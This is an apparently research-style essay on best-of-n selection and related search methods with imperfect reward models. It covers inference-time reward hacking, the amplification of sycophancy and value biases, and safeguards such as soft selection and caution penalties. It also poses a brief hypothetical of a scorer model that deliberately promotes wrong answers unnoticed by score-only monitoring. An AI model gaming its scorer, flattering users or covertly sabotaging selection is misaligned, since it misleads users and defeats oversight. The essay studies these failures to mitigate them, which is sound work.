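In some later experiments, accuracy fell much faster. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with three small reward models. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell with all three. With OASST, the best of the three, it peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy with OASST fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

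The quality of the scorer makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 samples per GSM8K question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Selecting answers with OASST, a scorer with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's unselected answers. Selecting with ArmoRM, a reward model about five times as large, raised it by 13.1%. Both scorers chose from the same samples, so the difference came entirely from how they ranked them.

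In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, OASST ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. The question says that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. It asks for the difference between Raymond and David. The model set out its algebra in numbered steps but took half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's, so its answer was 50 pounds instead of 100. For a different question, OASST ranked a short, correct answer 976th. *Fixing the Broken Compass*, by Li, Cao and colleagues, reports more generally that wrong answers the model rarely gives tend to receive high scores. A larger sample contains more of these answers. The paper also reports that reward models did worse than majority voting on easy questions.

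### Why the curve turns

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They define inference-time reward hacking as what happens when stronger selection keeps raising the score and the KL divergence but lowers the true reward. They call the point where the true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold.

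The threshold depends on how true quality varies along the scorer's ranking. Suppose that, for some prompt, the lowest-scoring half of the model's possible answers are wrong, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are right, and the top 1% are wrong but impressive. Best-of-n then returns a right answer with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. That is 49% for one sample and 93% for six, but 37% for a hundred and under 1% for five hundred. Six samples usually include a right answer and nothing from the top 1%, but five hundred almost always include an answer from the top 1%, which is then selected over the right ones.

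Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. If the top 0.01% of answers in the example are right again, accuracy rises to 93% at six samples, falls to about 5% near 460 and climbs back to 95% at 30,000. A safer claim is that if quality rises and then falls along the ranking, more samples will eventually hurt. The theorem's title refers to the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but the paper lists cases in which quality only improves. A decline depends on whether the very highest-scoring answers are worse than those slightly below them.

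Huang and colleagues start instead from the scorer's average error. Let ε² be its mean squared error on ordinary outputs from the model. Best-of-n makes each output at most n times as likely as it is under the model, so the mean squared error on the outputs it returns is at most n · ε², and the average error is at most √(n · ε²). If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on the average error reaches 1 at 100 samples and no longer guarantees anything.

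They also measure coverage with a coefficient C, which is large when coverage is poor. If the goal is to do as well as a random correct answer, and correct answers have prior probability p, then C = 1/p. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, best-of-n falls short of the goal by at most

C/n + √(n · ε²)

on the same scale. The first part is the risk of not having drawn a good answer, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of choosing a bad answer because of the scorer's mistakes, and it grows. The best compromise is at roughly (C/ε)^(2/3) samples, or about 2,000 if C is 100 and ε is 0.001. In practice, as Huang and colleagues note, a developer may have no way of knowing where the turning point lies for a particular prompt.

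No cleverer selection method can remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there is some combination of true rewards and scorer, with mean squared error ε², for which the method falls short by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

The result applies when C is at least 16. If one answer in a hundred is right and ε² is 0.01, the shortfall is at least 25 percentage points. A simple case shows why such a limit must exist. If 1% of answers are right, and the scorer gives full marks to those and to another 1% that are wrong, its mean squared error is only 0.01. But a method with no information to distinguish the two groups will choose wrongly half the time, even with a billion samples.

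### Large errors and small ones

These guarantees cover the worst case, in which the scorer's errors may fall anywhere. In a more ordinary case, the outcome depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Suppose that an answer's score S is its quality V plus an error X that has nothing to do with quality, and that quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then an identity known as Tweedie's formula gives the average quality of the answers that score exactly s:

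E[V | S = s] = − (d/ds) ln m(s)

where m(s) is the density of scores at s. High scores are good evidence of quality if the density drops steeply at the top, and poor evidence if it trails off slowly.

If the errors follow the same bell curve as quality, the average quality at score s is s/2, so it keeps rising with the score. The best of a thousand samples has an average quality of 2.3, and the best of a million 3.4. If large errors become rarer by a factor of e for each additional point, average quality levels off at 1. If the density of large errors falls only as the inverse cube of their size, average quality is about 3/s. An answer that scores 10 is then only about 0.3 better than average, and one that scores 1,000 is about 0.003 better, by which point the search is selecting almost purely for error.

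Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa generalized this contrast. Errors have a *heavy tail* if large ones become rare more slowly than exponentially. When errors have a heavy tail and quality has a lighter one, extreme selection returns average quality to its level without selection. When errors have a light tail, quality can keep improving. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extended the result to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They also measured several reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, which is somewhat reassuring. Heavy-tailed errors harm even best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, because overrated answers fill the top of the ranking.

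This model can't explain the worst of the measured declines. When the scorer's errors are unrelated to quality, extreme selection can become useless, but it doesn't make the answers worse than unselected ones. Phi-3-Mini's answers did become worse when OASST selected them, so OASST must have overrated answers that were more likely to be wrong. Light tails offer little protection against this, because the bad answers stay at the top of the ranking whether the scorer overrates them by a little or a lot.

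A scorer's accuracy on a standard test only roughly predicts how well selection with it will work. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the truth and measured how well selection with the other nine worked. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. Scorers of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different losses. The usual test compares pairs of ordinary answers, whereas a search over thousands of samples depends on the few that score highest.

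The errors could also be deliberate, if the scorer is itself a model with bad dispositions. Suppose a scorer rates 1,000 answers, the scores follow a bell curve, and 20% of the answers near the top are wrong. A search that returns the highest-rated answer will be wrong 20% of the time. If the scorer instead promoted a wrong answer whenever there was one among its five highest-rated, the search would be wrong 67% of the time. Someone who monitored only the scores would not notice, because even the fifth-best of 1,000 answers typically scores higher than the best of 100.

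### Softer selection

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling before more samples lower true quality. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find that point. It takes a calibration set of answers with both the scorer's ratings and trustworthy ones, works out how true quality varies along the scorer's ranking, and solves for the number of samples at which true quality peaks. In the example with the impressive wrong answers, that number would be six. The trustworthy ratings might come from a better judge that is impractical to use on every sample. The method helps only if later prompts resemble those in the calibration set.

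HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which chooses among the samples randomly, by setting how strongly the odds favour high scores. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, which they altered so that higher scores meant lower quality among the top-scoring answers. When they altered only the top 5%, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more samples.

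A more realistic test used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and small scorers trained on the preferences of a larger reward model. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Where true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, tuning the number of samples or the softness of the selection kept quality near its peak. With some scorers, selection lowered true quality from the start, so the best setting was not to select at all.

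Another of their methods, *Best-of-Poisson*, changes only the number of samples. It draws that number from a Poisson distribution and returns the best answer. KL-penalized reinforcement learning aims for an ideal reweighted distribution. If scores are uniform, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds that distribution's by at most 0.007 nats at the same average score. A developer could therefore try different penalty strengths without training a new model for each one. But the distribution it approximates still gives extra weight to answers the scorer overrates, so Best-of-Poisson needs tuning as much as best-of-n does.

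Soft selection makes less difference when the scorer is good. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) drew up to 256 answers per prompt, using prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and had another model judge the results. With a strong reward model, harmlessness improved substantially as n grew. With a weak one, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the damage. But the scores with the weak model all stayed within a few hundredths of 0.5 on a normalized scale, so there was little damage to reduce, and a better scorer would have helped far more. Aminian and colleagues also prove that soft selection limits drift regardless of the number of samples. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the odds of selecting an answer rise as exp(β · score), the KL divergence never exceeds β nats.

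Huang and colleagues' *InferenceTimePessimism* limits the probability ratio itself. It discards answers that score below a threshold λ and gives each of the others a ratio of (score − λ)/β, where the developer chooses β. The algorithm estimates λ from the samples, then goes through them, accepting each with a probability proportional to its ratio, and returns the first one it accepts. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, it discards answers below the 55th percentile, and the ratio rises in a straight line to about 4.5 for the best answers. Drawing more samples doesn't raise this maximum. The method resembles a quantilizer, except that the ratio increases with the score instead of being the same for every answer above the threshold.

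Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β the method matches their lower bound up to a constant, which best-of-n can't always do. In their GSM8K experiment with Phi-3-Mini, it turned OASST's 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With ArmoRM it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n. The comparison favored the new method, because it used the best β found while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 samples. Yu and colleagues observe that the method has difficulty beating best-of-n when n is well chosen. Huang and colleagues' theory helps explain this, since best-of-n at the right n is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. The new method's main benefit is protection against drawing too many samples.

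Yu and colleagues leave the selection rule alone and change the score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. On unusual answers the network predicts badly, and their "caution" penalty subtracts a multiple of its error from the score. It moved the laundry answer from 1st place to 996th, and the short correct answer to the other question from 976th to 1st. They trained the network on GSM8K questions only, and used it on all three benchmarks:

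| Selection by | GSM8K, peak and at n = 512 | MATH-500, peak and at n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak and at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score with caution penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and choose the answer that looked most familiar. Some of this may come from formatting, since the familiar answers usually ended with the result in the required form and the laundry answer did not. Still, the result matters to anyone who hopes to keep a searched model close to an imitative one, because a preference for typical answers improved accuracy here. It won't do so on every task. When most people make the same mistake, the familiar answer is wrong, and in a search for new ideas,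 a penalty on unusual answers would remove the outputs the search is meant to find.

For questions with a short final answer, voting can also reduce the influence of a single overrated sample. Rakhsha and colleagues draw N answers, form thousands of random subsets of them, take the highest-scoring answer in each subset, and return the result that wins most often. If one of 64 answers is wrong but has the highest score, ordinary best-of-64 always returns it. A subset of eight drawn with replacement includes that answer only 12% of the time, so it can win at most about 12% of the votes. The subsets have to be small, because subsets of 64 would include it 63% of the time and it would still win. Across five benchmarks, three language models and two reward models, the method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations. It works when the most likely result of best-of-n is right, even if that result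 is far from certain.

### A defence of best-of-n

Sriraman and Block argue that the case against best-of-n depends on how one measures success. Huang and colleagues used the average true reward, but nobody observes that reward for open-ended writing. People only say which of two answers they prefer, and reward models are trained on those comparisons. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success as the win rate against the model's ordinary answers, and the scorer's error as the probability that it picks the wrong winner from two such answers. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other way of selecting among samples can do much better in the worst case.

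The two results are compatible because an average can depend mostly on a few rare answers of enormous value, which best-of-n may handle badly, while a win rate counts each of those answers as a single win. But too many samples can lower the win rate too. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss from the scorer's mistakes grows in proportion to n, and if the scorer picks the wrong winner in 1% of comparisons, the bound guarantees nothing by 100 samples.

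Their penalized version of best-of-n prevents this. Its exact solution is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, where M is the probability ratio above which the penalty applies. The loss from the scorer's mistakes then depends on M, which the developer sets, and not on n. Taylor had derived the same rule out of concern about unknown harms. Sriraman and Block nevertheless expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers can tune n.

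This defence is persuasive for everyday quality but not for rare disasters. A win rate measures how often an answer is better, but not how much worse it is when it loses. A search that improves 999 answers in 1,000 and makes the other one catastrophic has a win rate of 99.9%.

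## Which traits selection amplifies

Best-of-n changes how often a trait appears only if the trait is related to the score. If a model's flattering answers score no better or worse than its other answers, the selected answers will be flattering exactly as often as the model's answers are without selection, however many samples are drawn. If flattering answers tend to score higher, flattery increases by an amount that depends on where those answers lie in the ranking.

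### The covariance rule

For a single prompt, let g be 1 for an output that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it. The average of g under the prior, written E[g], is the trait's original rate. Let u again be the share of the prior that scores lower than a given output. Best-of-n makes that output n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, so the trait's rate after the search is

E[ g · n · uⁿ⁻¹ ]

where the average still runs over the prior. Since u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of uⁿ⁻¹ is 1/n. The original rate E[g] therefore equals n · E[g] · E[uⁿ⁻¹], and subtracting it gives

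change in rate = n · ( E[g · uⁿ⁻¹] − E[g] · E[uⁿ⁻¹] ) = n · Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if outputs with the trait tend to rank high, negative if they tend to rank low, and zero if the trait is unrelated to the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this rule, assuming that scores never tie. It also proves a version for KL-penalized reinforcement learning, in which an exponential of the score replaces the power of u. Unlike the best-of-n rule, which describes what the procedure actually does, this version describes only ideal training.

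If a is the original rate, the change also equals n · a(1 − a) times the difference between the average of uⁿ⁻¹ for outputs with the trait and for outputs without it. The change is zero if the model always or never shows the trait, because a(1 − a) is then zero. For example, if a model names Paris as the capital of France whatever the user believes, search cannot amplify mistaken agreement on that question.

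The rule also applies to good traits. For example, a search for persuasive messages makes a negotiator less honest only if dishonest messages tend to score higher.

### Gradual and concentrated traits

Suppose the chance of flattery rises steadily with the score, so that an answer at quantile u flatters with probability 0.2u. The flattery rate before the search is then 10%. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers gives quantile u a weight of n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the average rate becomes 0.2 · n/(n + 1), which stays below 20% however large n is.

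Suppose another trait, such as a trick that fools the scorer, appears in all outputs that score in the top 0.1% and no others. The search returns an output with this trait unless all n samples miss the top 0.1%, so the probability of returning one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Trait that rises steadily with the score | Trait that fills the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 19.7% | 6.2% |
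| 1,000 | 19.98% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 19.998% | 99.995% |

The steadily rising trait increases mostly over the first few samples, and a tester could see it in a modest number of ordinary answers. The concentrated trait is harder to notice. Someone who read 1,000 single answers would have a 37% chance of never seeing it, although a search over 1,000 samples would return it most of the time. At n = 64, the rate at which search returns it is already close to the n-fold ceiling of 6.4%.

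A trait can also become more common and then rarer as n grows, as accuracy did with weak reward models. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the mistake, but 90% of the corrections are dull and score 0, while 10% are excellent and score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, 1 against 0.5. The search returns an agreeing answer if it draws at least one and no excellent corrections, which happens with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ. That is 50% for one sample, 77% for four, and 4% for 64. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar reversal for reinforcement learning. The average score of answers with a trait can therefore be a poor guide to what strong selection will do.

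A developer can use the rule to predict a trait's rate without running the search. They score a large batch of single samples, note which have the trait, and take a weighted average for any n well below the batch size. For larger n, the prediction depends on the few highest-scoring samples and becomes unreliable.

With a pass-or-fail scorer, a trait's rate among selected outputs approaches its rate among passing outputs as the number of samples, n, grows. If 10% of a model's programs contain a rude comment, and 12% of those that pass the tests do, more samples will not push the rate among selected programs above 12%. This limit is reassuring for traits that have little to do with passing, but less so for cheating, since false passes can outnumber real ones on hard problems.

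### Flattery

One such trait that researchers have measured in detail is *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour it by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure.

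In one experiment, a language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct the user. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

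They then sorted the prompts by this tilt and ran best-of-n on each group, using samples from a different model that was not instructed to agree with or correct the user. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The tilt thus predicted the direction of the drift, even though it was measured on other models' answers.

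The instructions may have affected style as well as content. A model told to support the user may write more warmly and hedge less, and the reward model might be responding to that. This hardly matters for predicting the drift, because selection amplifies agreement whether the reward model favors it directly or favors a tone that comes with it. But a developer trying to correct the drift would need to know which it is, because removing the preference for agreement might leave the preference for the tone.

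So selection with these reward models made the model more truthful on most prompts. Earlier experiments at Anthropic also gave mixed results. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected among them with the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As the number of answers to select from grew from 1 to 32, the selected answers became less likely to repeat a wrong answer the user had suggested or the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

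A better scorer would have reduced flattery further. Sharma and colleagues made one simply by adding a short exchange before the conversation being rated, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Selection with this version of the reward model consistently produced less sycophantic answers. They also tracked Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning, which used the unmodified reward model, and found that it came to repeat users' mistakes about poems more often. The unmodified reward model therefore reduced this kind of flattery under selection but did not prevent its increase under training. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments began from different models and the training used its own mixture of prompts.

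Their hardest test used 266 common misconceptions, sorted by Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true. They instructed Claude 1.3 to agree convincingly with the user's mistaken belief, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception, and looked for answers that refuted it anyway. In the hardest group, the answer the Claude 2 reward model ranked first was still sycophantic for about 75% of the misconceptions. With an oracle, an ideal scorer that always prefers a truthful answer, the figure was about 25%.

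An oracle with that preference can fail only if none of the answers is truthful, so for about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, none of the 4,096 samples corrected the user. This suggests that the instructed model did so less than about once in 1,400 attempts. For about half, at least one sample corrected the user, but the reward model ranked a flattering answer above it. A better scorer could fix only these cases. Fixing the cases where no sample corrected the user would require a prior more willing to correct people, which a model without instructions to flatter would presumably have.

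### Why scorers favour agreement

The usual explanation is that people like agreement, and reward models learn this preference from them. Shapira and colleagues make the link precise for a reward model that fits its raters' choices perfectly. In the standard model of such choices, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. The average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers is therefore the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer.

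An average of log-odds can hide which answers rank highest. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are absurd and win only 2% of the time. The average log-odds are 0.9 · 0.405 − 0.1 · 3.892, or about −0.02, so the reward model appears to score agreement very slightly below correction. But the absurd answers rank at the bottom, and the other agreeing answers rank at the top. If half the model's answers agree and all corrections score the same, best-of-8 returns an agreeing answer 99% of the time.

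The preference for agreement in real data is weaker than the usual explanation suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements between pairs of answers. The two answers were often equally agreeable, but when they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third, which sampled annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. On false moral or interpersonal claims, users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, clearly favoured the more agreeable answer, while the international annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

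Selection can still turn a weak preference into a noticeable one. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and half correct the user, scores follow a bell curve in each group, and an agreeing answer outscores a correcting one in 59% of pairs. The search then returns an agreeing answer about 68% of the time with 64 samples and 74% with 1,000. If agreeing answers score higher in only 52% of pairs, the search returns one about 56% of the time with 1,000 samples.

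The prior also contributes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented models. After pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

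Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples both train a model to imitate, so imitative models seem to acquire much of this flattery from their data. If so, a search that perfectly preserved the prior's dispositions would also preserve its flattery.

### Other values in reward models

Reward models also have biases that nobody intended. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on short questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every possible answer consisting of a single token, the unit of text a model reads. That came to about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the model. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers very differently. The models also systematically gave low scores to references to some groups of people, including Black people,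 Jews and gay people. The paper suggests that this may be an unintended effect of training for harmlessness.

Part of the disagreement comes from the language models that developers turn into reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma, using lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and skills, and with "communion", such as love and friends. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one ranked variations of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one ranked variations of "Love" highest.

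The same leanings were present in the original language models before any preference training. Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of reward models on identical data to see whether the difference would disappear. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared in their Llama and Gemma models. But it persisted in another developer's models after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that developer's training method preserves more of the original model.

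Neither study ran best-of-n, but the rankings show how it could change a short answer. Suppose a model answers the question about the greatest thing with "Love" 5% of the time and "Freedom" 5% of the time. Each word then has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples. A search whose scorer ranks "Love" first will return "Love" 96% of the time, and one whose scorer ranks "Freedom" first will return "Freedom" just as often. Both searches use the same underlying model, but someone who talked only to the two systems would conclude that they had different values.

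Longer answers mix many considerations, so selection would usually affect each one less. A scorer built from the same language model wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, because it may share the model's leanings and so strengthen them.

### Side effects and variety

Selection's main advantage over retraining for preserving values is that it can't change a trait unrelated to the score, whereas retraining can.

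Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that best-of-n achieves nearly the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. The best possible reweighting of the prior wins less than one percentage point more often at n = 2, and its advantage shrinks as n grows. They also measured answer length, as an example of something the developer did not mean to change. In tests that started from a small model (2.8 billion parameters) and used dialogue and summarization prompts, selecting the best of eight answers hardly changed the average length. DPO and IPO, two training methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, nearly doubled it at settings with a comparably high win rate.

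The estimated KL divergence poorly reflected these changes in length. Two models can have the same estimated divergence from the prior and still differ greatly in a trait any reader would notice.

Gui and colleagues attribute the longer answers to a loophole in the training. IPO rewards the model for widening the ratio between the probabilities of the better and worse answers, which the model can do by making both less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. The lost probability must shift to other answers, and in practice it tended to shift to very long ones. Best-of-n doesn't have this loophole, because it multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on the output's rank.

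For a trait that varies by degree, such as length, the covariance rule gives the size of the side effect:

change in average = ρ · σ · (n − 1)/√(2n − 1)

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation under the prior, and ρ is its correlation with uⁿ⁻¹. If ρ is 0.1, best-of-8 moves the trait's average by 0.18 standard deviations and best-of-64 moves it by 0.56. The small change that Gui and colleagues measured at n = 8 is therefore little evidence about searches over thousands of samples, where even a weak correlation can have a large effect. Their experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, which they compared with best-of-n only in theory.

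Reinforcement learning has a different side effect. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with human feedback gave less varied answers, but performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input, than models that had only imitated example answers.

Best-of-n also reduces variety. If scores are unrelated to how probable an output is, two separate searches on the same prompt are n²/(2n − 1) times as likely to return the same output as two single samples are, or about n/2 times. For n = 64 the factor is about 32, so a model that repeats itself once in a million pairs of answers would do so about once in 31,000, which few users would notice. The search mainly removes variety that affects the score. If a model expresses ten political opinions equally often and the choice of opinion doesn't affect the score,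 all ten remain equally common after the search. If one opinion always scores higher than the others, best-of-64 will return it 99.9% of the time.

### Penalizing agreement

If the scorer favours agreement, a developer can subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps reinforcement learning from making agreement more common than in the original model. If the scores of agreeing and correcting answers have the same spread, and agreeing answers average one point higher, the penalty is one point. If agreeing answers are unusually common among the very highest scores, the penalty has to grow as training optimises more strongly for high scores. They prove that this correction changes the outcome of ideal training as little as possible, but they did not test it. They report that Papadatos and Freedman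 had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score.

With best-of-n, a developer can also keep the rate fixed without choosing a penalty. The search checks whether its first sample agrees with the user, then returns the highest-scoring sample of the same kind. For any n, it agrees exactly as often as the model does. Like the minimal penalty, this only prevents an increase, so a model that flatters half the time will continue to do so.

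All of these methods require a way to tell when the user is wrong, since agreeing with a correct claim is not flattery. They also require a reliable detector of agreement, which can be implicit in what an answer emphasizes or leaves out. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its systematic errors.

Even a fairly accurate detector can fail under strong selection. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with a mistake, that the scorer ranks all of them above every correction, and that a detector catches 95% of them. A penalty large enough to rule out every answer it catches still leaves the other 5%, which make up 2.5% of all answers. A set of 64 samples includes at least one of these 80% of the time, and the search then returns it. The system would agree with the mistake more often than the model does without search, and the detector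 would miss it every time.

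## Tree search and step-by-step guidance

Best-of-n chooses once, after the model has finished writing. A search that guides every step can make hundreds of choices within one answer, and their effects on the answer's probability multiply. It can therefore move the output much further from the prior than best-of-n does, with much less computation.

### Reweighting the next word

The gentlest kind of guidance adjusts the odds of each next token. It relies on a *value estimate*, which predicts the final score if the model finished the answer unaided. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, draw each token z with probability

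s(z) ∝ p(z) · exp( λ · V(z) )

Here p(z) is the probability of token z under the prior given the text so far, V(z) is the value estimate after adding z, and λ sets the strength of the guidance.

With a pass-or-fail scorer, one can multiply p(z) by the chance that the model's own continuation would pass. Suppose a model starts a proof by induction 90% of the time and by contradiction 10% of the time, and that it completes 10% of the inductions and 60% of the contradictions. The products are 0.09 and 0.06, so the guided model starts by contradiction 0.06/0.15 = 40% of the time, which is also the share of contradictions among the unguided model's successful proofs.

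*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this agreement is general. If the value estimates are exact, guiding every step gives the same distribution as sampling whole answers until one passes. Guidance multiplies the probability of each step by the chance of passing after it, divided by the chance before it. For an answer that passes, these ratios multiply to 1/w, where w is the model's overall pass rate. In the example w is 15%, so no proof becomes more than 6.7 times as likely, however many steps it has.

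Guidance reduces computation. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a probability ratio of at most 2 at each step can compound to 2^H over H steps. For a proof of 30 steps, sampling whole answers could take about a billion attempts, while a guided search would need about two candidates per step. But the guided search requires exact values, which are usually too hard to compute, so developers train a network on the model's own completed samples to predict them.

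### Best-of-k on each block

Mudgal and colleagues also tested a more forceful method. The model writes k short continuations, called blocks, the search keeps the one with the highest value estimate, and the process repeats from there. If an answer has 20 blocks and k is 4, the model writes as many tokens as it would for best-of-4 on whole answers, but the limits on drift are very different.

| | Best-of-4 on whole answers | Best-of-4 on each of 20 blocks |
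|---|---|---|
| Highest possible probability ratio | 4 | 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion |
| KL divergence, at most (nats) | 0.64 | 12.7 |

Best-of-n on whole answers would need about 900,000 samples to allow 12.7 nats. Mudgal and colleagues kept their experiments below 10 nats because models show significant signs of overfitting to the scorer beyond that.

The effect is strongest on traits that can appear in every block. Suppose a model makes each block of an answer evasive 30% of the time, and a verifier always ranks evasive blocks above candid ones. Without guidance, a 20-block answer has 6 evasive blocks on average. Best-of-4 on whole answers, ranked by how many evasive blocks they contain, raises this to about 8, and best-of-4 on each block raises it to about 15. The chance that an answer is entirely evasive is one in 29 billion without guidance, at most one in 7 billion with best-of-4 on whole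 answers, and one in 240 with best-of-4 on each block.

The same multiplication makes the method efficient. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded a small Google model for longer replies, choosing among 6 continuations per block gave nearly the same length and divergence as choosing among 50 whole replies. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that best-of-4 on 16-token blocks beat best-of-16 on whole answers of 256 tokens, scored by the lowest of several rewards. Divergence was at most 10.2 nats for the blocks and 1.8 for the whole answers, so the higher-scoring method could have drifted much further from the original model.

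On helpfulness and harmlessness, where the scorer had to measure quality, block guidance substantially improved Mudgal and colleagues' model, but less than best-of-n did at the same divergence. Shorter blocks generally gave less improvement for the same divergence. The value network picked the answer that people had preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from. Guidance also made replies longer, and a length penalty removed this side effect but also some of the improvement.

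### Beam search

Block guidance commits to one continuation at a time, whereas beam search keeps W partial answers. If beam search samples k continuations of each from the model, then after H steps it can make an answer W · kᴴ times as likely as it was under the model alone. Some versions score every possible next token instead of sampling. The prior then affects the result only through the value estimates, and an answer with a prior probability of one in a trillion can become certain.

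Beam search can miss the best answers even with a perfect verifier. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes a random string of 20 binary digits. A string that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, a 1-in-1,024 chance, and otherwise earns nothing. The average reward is twice as high after a 1 as after a 0. Unless it keeps more than 512 partial strings at a time, a beam search guided by these averages discards every string that starts with 0, so it earns only 1/512. Sampling strings in proportion to their probability times their reward would earn the full reward a third of the time.

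The fault arises because the search looks for the string with the highest reward, while the verifier scores each partial string by the average reward of its completions. If the verifier instead gave the highest reward still reachable from each partial string, even a beam of width one would find the best string. Developers use averages because they can estimate them from ordinary samples.

### Monte Carlo tree search

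Each round of Monte Carlo tree search follows the tree from the root to a beginning that the search has not yet extended, adds a step, estimates its value, and updates the averages along the path. At each fork, a common rule chooses the step a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

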